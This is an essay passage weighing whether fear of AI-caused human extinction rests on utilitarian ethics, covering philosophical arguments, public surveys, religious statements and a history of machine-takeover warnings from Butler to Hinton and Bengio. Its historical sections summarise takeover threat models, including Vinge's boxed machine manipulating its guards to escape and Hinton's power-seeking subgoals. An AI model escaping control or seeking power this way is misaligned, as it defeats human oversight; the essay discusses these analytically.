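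The argument about earlier generations has conservative roots. In his 1790 attack on the French Revolution, the politician Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. People inherit languages, laws and medicines that they could never have made for themselves. They can't repay the dead, but they can pass the inheritance on. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted on Goodreads, Ord compares this to a relay race and writes that dropping the baton might wrong "not only the people of the future, but the people of the past". According to Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Beard and Kaczmarek argue that people in the past made grave sacrifices for later generations, and that these will be worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living.

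A problem with this argument is that the dead wanted many different things. Crusaders died for a Christian Jerusalem, but few people think we owe them that. Other sacrifices have already achieved their aim, so the women who went to prison for the vote did not suffer for nothing, even if humanity ends this century. A debt to the past is a reason not to throw away what people have built, but it doesn't explain why humanity should last another million years rather than another thousand.

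According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, Ord thinks his conclusion holds whether a person's ethics rest on consequences, rules, virtue, common sense or a sense of wonder. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that Ord doesn't fully explain why humanity's disappearance should matter to people alive now, or how much they should sacrifice to prevent it. The reviewer adds that people today could become "moral slaves" to the future if it counts in full.

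Shulman and Thornley argued that accepting the longtermist case would commit governments to too much sacrifice. Ord replied that someone can care equally about people in every century and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens, just as someone can care equally about foreigners without giving them everything. The spending he proposes on existential risk is modest. It would rise at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of the world's income, and perhaps reach 1% in the longer term.

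In the same reply, he said he was inclined to call someone a longtermist if they were deeply moved by Burke's idea of a partnership across generations and didn't want theirs to be the one that broke a chain of 10,000 others. If longtermism includes such people, critics are more likely to be right that longtermism explains the concern about extinction, but less likely to be right that utilitarianism does. The response to Ord was that such arguments may well avoid being too demanding, but a government can't use them to work out how far a billion dollars must lower the risk to be worth spending. This objection is fair and applies to most of the arguments in this section.

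### Scheffler's doomsday

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose books include *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, has tried to explain why people should care about the end of humanity if they won't live to see it. *The Afterlife* (Scheffler 2012) asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent because the asteroid won't affect them, or would add up the joy and suffering it would prevent to decide whether it was bad news. To Scheffler, this suggests that people's attachment to humanity isn't entirely consequentialist.

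He expects that people would also lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in continuing, because a cure could be decades away and would help patients for only a short time. People who reform institutions, protect forests or keep up a tradition might feel the same way.

The asteroid would kill your children and friends, which could explain the horror by itself. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been able to have a baby for 25 years. Everyone can still live out a normal life, but James imagines people falling into apathy and despair and no longer enjoying even music, food and sex. Scheffler finds this plausible. He concludes that people depend on the existence of future strangers more than they realise. In one respect they depend on it more than on their own survival, since most people find life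 worthwhile even though they know that they and everyone they love will die.

Scheffler admits that he is guessing how people would react, and he leaves out those who believe in a personal life after death. The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the published lectures in Boston Review, raises the deeper problem that humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does. If people's lives have value only when valuable lives follow them, the last generation's lives have none, so their parents' lives have none either, and so on back through every generation. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme. He thinks much of what makes life good, such as friendship, games and music, is good whether or not anyone comes later.

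Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, two philosophers who commented on Scheffler's lectures, pointed out that he has given people a selfish reason to want humanity to continue, since its end would spoil their own lives. Johnston adds that a few more generations might satisfy that reason. Scheffler's argument therefore can't support the longtermist's concern for the next billion years. But it can still support concern about AI if the danger is a few decades away, as many people who fear it believe.

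### Humanity as something valuable in itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. People already think this way about great works of art, cultures and natural wonders. He thinks humanity is special because of its capacity for language, reason, morality, art and science. The right response to something with such value is to cherish and preserve it, which doesn't require making more of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx wants it to survive but has no reason to want a thousand sphinxes.

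Frick and a total utilitarian can therefore disagree about which futures are best. A population of one million lasting 300,000 years and a population of ten billion lasting 30 years would both add up to 300 billion years of life. If the lives are equally good, the total utilitarian has no preference, but Frick would choose the longer history. Many people seem to agree with him. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a longer future with fewer people alive at any one time. They take this as evidence that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond anyone's welfare.

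In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx. Trees die, so preserving a forest requires letting new ones grow, and preserving humanity likewise requires creating new people. She also questions what Frick wants to preserve. If a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, the species would survive without most of the capacities he values. But if those capacities are what matters, something other than human beings could have them. An AI civilisation that wrote music and made discoveries might then count as humanity's continuation, even if it had killed everyone. Frick's view gives us a good reason to fear an AI that would leave nothing of the kind behind, but someone who wants human beings in particular to survive needs a further reason, such as loyalty to their own kind.

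Fanciullo raises a different objection, about how much this extra value weighs. Everyone in the debate agrees that extinction would be better than an endless future of misery. In a less extreme future, half of all lives might be barely worth living and half barely not worth living, so that the good and bad cancel out. If making one of the good lives slightly bad would then make extinction better, humanity's final value was worth less than the difference between two nearly identical lives. If extinction would still be worse, Frick must say how many more lives would have to turn bad before it became better, and Fanciullo thinks any number would be arbitrary. He concludes that only the welfare of future people gives us reason to prevent extinction.

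That conclusion seems too strong. People who value both a forest and the jobs in a nearby mine can't say exactly how many jobs would justify cutting the forest down, but this doesn't show that the forest is worthless. Fanciullo shows that Frick's theory gives no clear answer in borderline cases, but AI extinction isn't a borderline case if most future lives would be good.

### Prudence, humility and recklessness

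Virtue ethicists could ask what sort of person would gamble with humanity, without asking what humanity is worth. A prudent engineer tests a system before relying on it, and a humble one suspects that she has missed something. Someone is reckless if he builds a machine that he believes might kill everyone and hurries because a competitor is close behind.

But whether these words apply to building superintelligence depends on how dangerous it is, and people disagree about that. If the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% is right, building it carefully may be no more reckless than other things that societies accept. People who predict doom can also lack humility, if they are overconfident. And someone with a fatal disease might see a long pause as timid rather than prudent. When people say it is reckless to build such a machine at all, they are mostly stating a conclusion they reached on other grounds.

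A virtue ethicist can give more definite advice about how to decide. Suppose two executives each launch an AI system with the same small risk. One has listened to critics, published her test results and set conditions under which she would stop. The other avoided the tests because he didn't want to know. A virtue ethicist can criticise the second without knowing how large the risk is, and can tell him what to do differently, but not how many years of delay would be enough.

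Virtue ethics also gives less guidance on where to give money. *Existential risk as common cause*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people with almost any values should care about extinction. Someone who lives for art, for example, should want to prevent it because the end of the world would also end art. The same is true of friendship, knowledge, justice and dozens of other goods. This shows that preventing extinction is good, but according to the essay, it becomes the most important task only if extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and people can do something about it.

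The essay also lists people who can reject the argument. Some think their responsibilities to those close to them outweigh any number of distant strangers. Others honour their values rather than promote them, a distinction the essay takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A pacifist who honours peace refuses to fight, even in a war that would make the world more peaceful. Followers of Aristotle or Kant might likewise live justly without thinking they must maximise justice in the future. So Ord's view that his conclusion holds on every kind of ethics is much easier to defend for the caution claim than for the priority claim.

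### Religious arguments

Religious leaders usually start from human dignity. In January 2025, the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that Pope Francis had approved. It teaches that people have dignity because God made them in his image, whatever their abilities. A machine that reasons better than people would therefore not be worth more, which rules out the utilitarian argument for letting superior minds replace us. The note also says that researchers' warnings that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival deserve serious attention.

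Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and the new pope saw AI as a similar challenge to dignity, justice and labour. In a message to Catholic AI developers that November, he wrote that people who invent technology can take part in God's work of creation, and that this gives their choices moral weight. This is an argument from stewardship, the idea that people look after a world that doesn't belong to them. It makes developers answerable for what they build, but it doesn't forbid powerful AI. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez went further in a letter to President Trump in 2025. They welcomed AI that could help cure diseases but opposed autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control.

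Faith can also make extinction seem less urgent. A Christian who commented on *Existential risk as common cause* suggested that believers should worry somewhat less than atheists, because God might act to protect humanity. Riedener acknowledges that there is no single Christian moral doctrine. The papal statements deal far more with work, war and human relationships than with extinction.

### How bad people think extinction would be

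Surveys are better evidence of what most people think than philosophers' guesses. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's comparison between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, and were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who mainly counts deaths should choose the first difference, and someone who mainly cares about humanity's future should choose the second. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

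Other participants saw a different version of the question. The researchers reminded some of them about the long-term consequences and told others that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long and happy future. In two further versions, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, or it killed zebras. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
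|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |

Most people apparently think first of the victims. Many also care about the future once someone mentions it, but a reminder alone didn't persuade a clear majority that extinction is uniquely bad. The infertility results only partly support Scheffler. When extinction killed no one, British participants were twice as likely to find it uniquely bad, but the rise among Americans was small enough to be due to chance. The zebra results fit Frick's view, since people who want to save a species are probably not adding up the happiness of future zebras.

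In a separate American sample of 183 people, 78% said human extinction would be bad. Those who expected a better future were considerably more likely to rate extinction as very bad (a correlation of 0.51). The correlation was much weaker (0.22) for the belief that a new happy person makes the world better, which is closer to what distinguishes total utilitarians.

The last column of the table is the best evidence here for the critics. Schubert and colleagues recruited these 71 people through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and groups concerned with existential risk, and kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Without any prompt, 24 of the 28 who answered the second question found extinction uniquely bad, so they evidently care about more than the number of deaths. But Burke, Scheffler and Frick could all give the same answer, so the result doesn't show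 that the participants are utilitarians. It also doesn't show whether they held this view before they chose the cause or learned it afterwards.

### What people would put first

People can think extinction is very bad without making its prevention their top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight social problems. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Its rankings varied more than those of any other problem. They also varied more than they would have if people had ranked the problems at random, so many people must have ranked it near the top or near the bottom.

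Public support for prioritizing extinction risk depends on how the question is asked. In a sample of 185 Americans asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Yet the median respondent put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% for reducing it to be the highest priority. In a Chinese sample of 143, the medians were 15% and 40%. The three reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad resemble Ord's: the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

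Coleman and colleagues also tested whether expected-value reasoning changes people's priorities. They gave some of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in it and told them to use it. Most learned the method, but they ranked extinction no higher against other problems than people without the training did. In another experiment, with 1,000 people, the researchers first asked how likely the death of a whole city would have to be before preventing it should come first. This lowered the probability at which people would put preventing extinction first from 20% to 9.5%, but again left their priorities almost unchanged. Brief training in expected-value reasoning is evidently not enough to give people longtermist priorities, though years in a movement that uses it constantly might have a different effect.

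### The Statement on Superintelligence

Ordinary people are more willing to endorse caution about AI in particular. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, campaigns on this issue, and the question covered all dangers, not just extinction. Still, a majority that large is unlikely to consist mainly of utilitarians or of people who have thought about the very distant future.

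The institute published the poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It mentions extinction as one concern among several, including the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

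They gave different reasons for signing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that developers see a significant chance of extinction, and that requiring adequate safety measures is not too much to ask. Bengio wanted scientists to learn how to build AI that can't harm people, and wanted the public to have a stronger say. Prince Harry said that AI should serve humanity rather than replace it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that make money by feeding people addictive content. None of these reasons requires anyone to count future lives, and Gordon-Levitt's doesn't concern extinction.

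Signatures like these are good evidence that people who aren't consequentialists also have reason to fear superintelligence, but they are poor evidence of effective altruists' motives. A doctor who gave up medicine to work on AI safety could defend her decision by citing Burke, the Pope or Prince Harry, even if Bostrom's estimate of how many people could live among the stars changed her mind.

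## Fears of machine takeover before effective altruism

Almost 150 years before effective altruism had a name, writers were warning that machines would take over. Most of these writers appealed to the wish to stay alive and free, and arguments about the wellbeing of vast numbers of future people came later. The history would support the critics' account if the early warnings had relied on those later arguments.

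### From Butler to Wiener

In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the sheep farmer and future novelist Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines evolve much as animals do, with human use taking the place of natural selection. People keep improving the machines that serve them and giving them more power to regulate themselves. He thought this power would eventually do for machines what intellect had done for humans, and make humans the inferior race.

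Butler expected the machines to keep people alive, because they would need us to feed, repair and build them. They would treat us roughly as we treat horses and dogs, and he thought people would probably be better off as domestic animals than in their "present wild state". Yet he called for the immediate destruction of every machine. The letter is partly satire (it also claims that eating meat has made farm animals happier on the whole), but it objects to servitude, even under kind masters. Someone who cared only about total wellbeing would have to welcome the future Butler describes.

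Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, raised the possibility of a machine takeover in two radio talks in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes one of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

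The other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, explains why Turing thought such machines were possible. A digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine if it has enough storage and the right program. If a brain is a machine of that kind, a computer could imitate it too. The programmers wouldn't need to foresee what the computer would do, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. Turing said people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept control by switching off the power at strategic moments. He compared this to the prospect of pigs or rats overtaking us, but thought the danger from machines was much closer and could reasonably make people anxious. He didn't conclude that the work should stop, because he hoped that trying to build a thinking machine would show how people think.

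Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave a more detailed account of what could go wrong. His argument, set out by Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, has three steps:

1. Machines that learn can develop strategies their designers didn't foresee. A checkers program could already beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.
2. Machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing. By the time someone decides to intervene, it may be too late, as when a driver brakes after the car has hit a wall.
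3. A machine pursues the purpose people put into it, which may not be the purpose they really want.

One of his examples is a bottle factory run by a program that maximizes production. The owner might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped making bottles six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody could give it enough experience of real nuclear wars without wiping out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

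The machines Wiener worried about could be dangerous without being conscious, hostile or even smarter than people. He also thought that people who want intelligent servants are asking for a contradiction, because complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He was essentially describing the alignment problem, more than 40 years before Bostrom wrote about paperclips. A factory owner who wants to stay in business, or a citizen who wants her country to survive, has enough reason to share his worry.

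### Good's change of mind

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In 1959 he wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, which would lead to an "explosion". He thought the result could be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

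Good (1965) nevertheless wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine soon. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, connects this claim to the Cold War. Computers had helped to defeat Germany, and Good hoped that a far more intelligent machine could solve problems such as the nuclear arms race. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

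In 1998, Good wrote in a biographical note that he suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. In both years he wanted humanity to survive, but he had reversed his view of how superintelligence would affect its chances.

Good used utilitarian reasoning in a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes. He argued that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon was a reason to start an association to study the safeguards, because the effects would be so large. In the same paper he considered a world in which machines had replaced people but weren't conscious. He wrote that its utility would be zero, which is better than the negative utility of the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery. The most openly utilitarian passage in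 these early texts therefore makes extinction look less bad than some of human history.

### Vinge and Joy

By the 1990s some writers thought the danger was only decades away. Vernor Vinge (1993), a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that greater-than-human intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030 and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought Good had described the runaway growth of intelligence correctly but had avoided discussing its worst consequences. Vinge argued that a machine that intelligent would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

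Vinge considered two ways of controlling a superintelligent machine and rejected both. The first was to confine the machine and use only its answers. But if it thought a million times faster than its guards, each of their days would give it the equivalent of more than 2,700 years to plan an escape. It could offer helpful advice that would eventually set it free. The second was to build strict rules into its mind. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. He thought competition would also defeat legal bans, since a country that forbade such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

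Vinge listed physical extinction as one possible result, but thought it might not be the most frightening, because people could survive under rulers who treated them as we treat animals. He mentioned Good's rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them, though he admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it. The rule appeals more to fairness than to total welfare.

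Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wider public. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) describes how a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that intelligent robots might be possible within his lifetime. One scenario that troubled him came from the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, whom Joy considered criminally insane. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions as society becomes more complicated, until switching them off would be suicidal, so the machines don't have to seize power. Another came from Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after superior competitors arrived from the north. Robot industries competing for energy and space might drive prices so high that people could no longer afford to live.

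Joy himself worried most about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but robots, engineered germs and microscopic machines could copy themselves and spread out of control. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international treaty. He acknowledged that inspectors would have to look inside private companies, and that this would reduce people's privacy and freedom.

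Joy gave several moral grounds for this, including self-preservation and the humility of engineers who have seen how often their systems fail. As an example of common sense, he cited his grandmother, a nurse who had opposed the overuse of antibiotics before scientists had the evidence. He also cited the Dalai Lama on compassion and universal responsibility. He was uneasy about saving humanity by settling other planets, because most people would remain on Earth, and he asked who would take responsibility for them. Someone who cared mainly about the number of future lives would be much less troubled by leaving them behind.

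Conservatives objected for other reasons. In "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature," published in *The New Atlantis* in 2003, the political theorist Charles Rubin criticized people who looked forward to intelligent machines replacing humans. He thought their hopes showed how little guidance modern science offered about the good life.

Anyone who believes the forecasts and wants to live and have some say in how they are governed has enough reason to share these fears. They don't also need to value people who will exist only if a takeover is prevented. But these writers were defending something like the caution claim, and none of them compared donating to prevent machine takeover with donating to cure the sick.

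### Leslie and Bostrom

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie put much more weight on future people. In *The End of the World* (1996), he surveyed threats from disease to high-energy physics experiments. He also defended the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, according to which we should be reluctant to believe we are among the very earliest humans who will ever live.

Suppose you are roughly the 100 billionth human, and there are only two possibilities. Either 200 billion people will ever live, or 200 trillion will. You begin by giving the smaller total a 5% chance. If you treat yourself as a random member of the human race, any particular place in the order is 1,000 times as likely if the total is smaller. The probability that humanity will end early then becomes

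0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 98%

Many philosophers reject the assumption that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. The argument also doesn't identify a cause of extinction. It increases whatever risk a person has already estimated from other evidence, and Leslie's estimate included the risk from intelligent machines. He put the overall chance of extinction in the next five centuries at about 30%, a figure that Joy cited.

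The doomsday argument has no moral premise, but Leslie also argued that people ought to keep humanity going because of the good lives it would contain. The abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) includes among the threats to humanity the arguments of philosophers "who see no duty to keep the human race in existence", and mentions that some people would welcome computers replacing us entirely.

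Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed machine intelligence alongside nuclear war and nanotechnology. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This is Wiener's third step with a far more powerful machine. Bostrom recommended that people concerned for humanity as a whole try to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. He called this a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims. In 2003 he added his utilitarian calculation of how many lives a catastrophe could prevent.

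Bostrom mainly contributed a reason to rank the risk of machine takeover above other problems. Wiener had already explained why a country should be careful with machines that learn, but a donor couldn't use his argument to choose between funding research on them and paying for a hospital.

### Why Yudkowsky changed sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky began by wanting machines to surpass people as soon as possible. In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", written as a teenager, he cited the roughly 150,000 people who die every day as a reason to hurry. He later described his reasoning in a series of blog posts in 2008. It went roughly as follows:

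1. Either something truly matters or nothing does.
2. If nothing does, people lose nothing that matters by building a superintelligence.
3. If something does, a superintelligence would be better than people at discovering what it is, and would act on what it found.
4. So people should build one as fast as they can.

In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to help bring this about. He began, at first only as a precaution, to consider what would happen if there were no objective morality for the machine to discover. Over the next few years he gave up the third step. He came to see intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. The paperclip machine, for instance, would have no reason to replace its goal with a kinder one. He concluded that his original plan could have killed everyone.

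By 2010 Yudkowsky's institute had a different purpose. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, he, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from the kind of intelligence explosion Good had described.

Yudkowsky cared about saving enormous numbers of lives before and after this change. That concern first led him to rush and later to urge caution, so it can't explain his fear by itself. His new belief was that a very intelligent machine need not be good. A deontologist who came to believe this would also have had a reason to stop.

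### How effective altruists took up the cause

Effective altruists encountered these arguments early because they knew the people making them. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Ord worked there, and the Centre for Effective Altruism later shared an office with the institute. In 2009, the year Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, and many of its readers later joined the movement. Carl Shulman, who wrote the paper with Yudkowsky and Salamon, later advised Open Philanthropy.

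Some of the first donors to AI safety weren't effective altruists. The investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supported Yudkowsky's institute when the movement was new or didn't yet exist. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and in January 2015 gave $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was initially unconvinced. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and declined to recommend it to donors. Among other things, he rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success made a donation worthwhile because the stakes were so large. In 2014 he wrote that he broadly accepted that most of the good people do might come from their effects on future generations, and that this made him more interested in preventing global catastrophes. In May 2016 he announced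 that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, which was distributing the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky thought that AI had at least a 10% chance of transforming the world within 20 years, and that few other donors were working on the risks.

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, listed these among its early grants for work on AI risk:

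| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley | $5,555,550 |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |

These six grants total about $43 million, more than two-thirds of which went to OpenAI. Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board, hoping to influence its approach to safety. Donors who feared superintelligence thus funded a company that was trying to build it, which lends some support to Gebru and Torres's claim that the movement helped drive the race to build AGI. However, OpenAI later raised far more from Microsoft and other investors.

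The movement's careers advice changed too. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, and it has ranked risks from AI as its most pressing problem since 2016. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate its new work on helping people make the transition to AGI go safely, while keeping its existing advice on other problems online. It gave three main reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much earlier than most of its staff would have predicted five years before; people still had a chance to influence AI before laws and norms were settled; and 80,000 Hours was well placed to help more people do so.

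Those reasons concern timing and opportunity rather than a new moral theory, and 80,000 Hours had already ranked AI as the top problem for nine years. But an organisation devoted to one cause, such as a leprosy charity, wouldn't have redirected its work because another problem had become more urgent. Effective altruists were unusually willing to switch because they choose causes by comparing how much good they can do. This attitude is consequentialist in Brennan's loose sense, though it doesn't require anyone to be a utilitarian.

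### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had little to do with this history before 2023. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for developing deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Both became worried after seeing how quickly AI was improving, and said so publicly.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. He had thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He explained this by comparing artificial neural networks with brains. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models at the time had perhaps one trillion. Yet a model like GPT-4 held far more factual knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that computers might have a better way of learning. They can also share what they learn faster than people, who have to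 teach one another slowly through language. If 10,000 copies of a model are each trained on different data, they can combine the changes in their connections so that every copy gains what the others learned.

He also warned that a machine able to set its own subgoals might seek more power, because power helps with almost any goal. These warnings don't depend on how many people could live in the future. Anyone who thinks a more capable being may soon compete with us for control has an obvious reason to worry.

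Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but after the release of ChatGPT he thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. In a May 2023 essay, "How Rogue AIs May Arise", he argued that brains are biological machines, so computers could in principle match and then surpass them. He also argued that giving a superintelligent system the ability to act on goals that didn't fully include human wellbeing could be catastrophic. He has said that he thought about his children and wondered whether his young grandson would have a life to live in 20 years.

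Their route to this fear wasn't completely separate from effective altruism. Bengio said he had known about the arguments for years but hadn't taken them seriously enough, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave a grant to the institute he led in Montreal. Gebru may also be right that Bengio's conversations with Tegmark influenced him. But both men's stated reasons were mainly about what AI could do and how soon, and Bengio's moral concern included a child who was already alive.

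### Ideas, money and institutions

Historically, consequentialism did not create the fear of machine takeover. People outside effective altruism had passed on ideas about it for over a century. Turing read Butler, Wiener cited Butler, Vinge quoted Good, and Yudkowsky took up the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Critics have a better case about what happened next. Leslie and Bostrom gave utilitarian reasons for treating extinction as uniquely important, and effective altruists provided money and jobs for people who wanted to prevent it. Before then, somebody who agreed with Wiener could write an article but would have struggled to find a paid job working on the problem. Karnofsky looked at such risks partly because he was interested in future generations. That interest wasn't enough to persuade him in 2012, however, and his decision in 2016 also relied on a forecast about AI.

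By 2023 the older fears of machine takeover and effective altruism had converged. The Center for AI Safety, which published that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, had received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Without such money, Hinton and Bengio would still have had their reasons for concern, but there might have been no statement for them to sign and no organisation to collect hundreds of other signatures. Governments soon began to pay for similar work. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and a minister could defend that spending to voters without appealing to the interests of people in the distant future.
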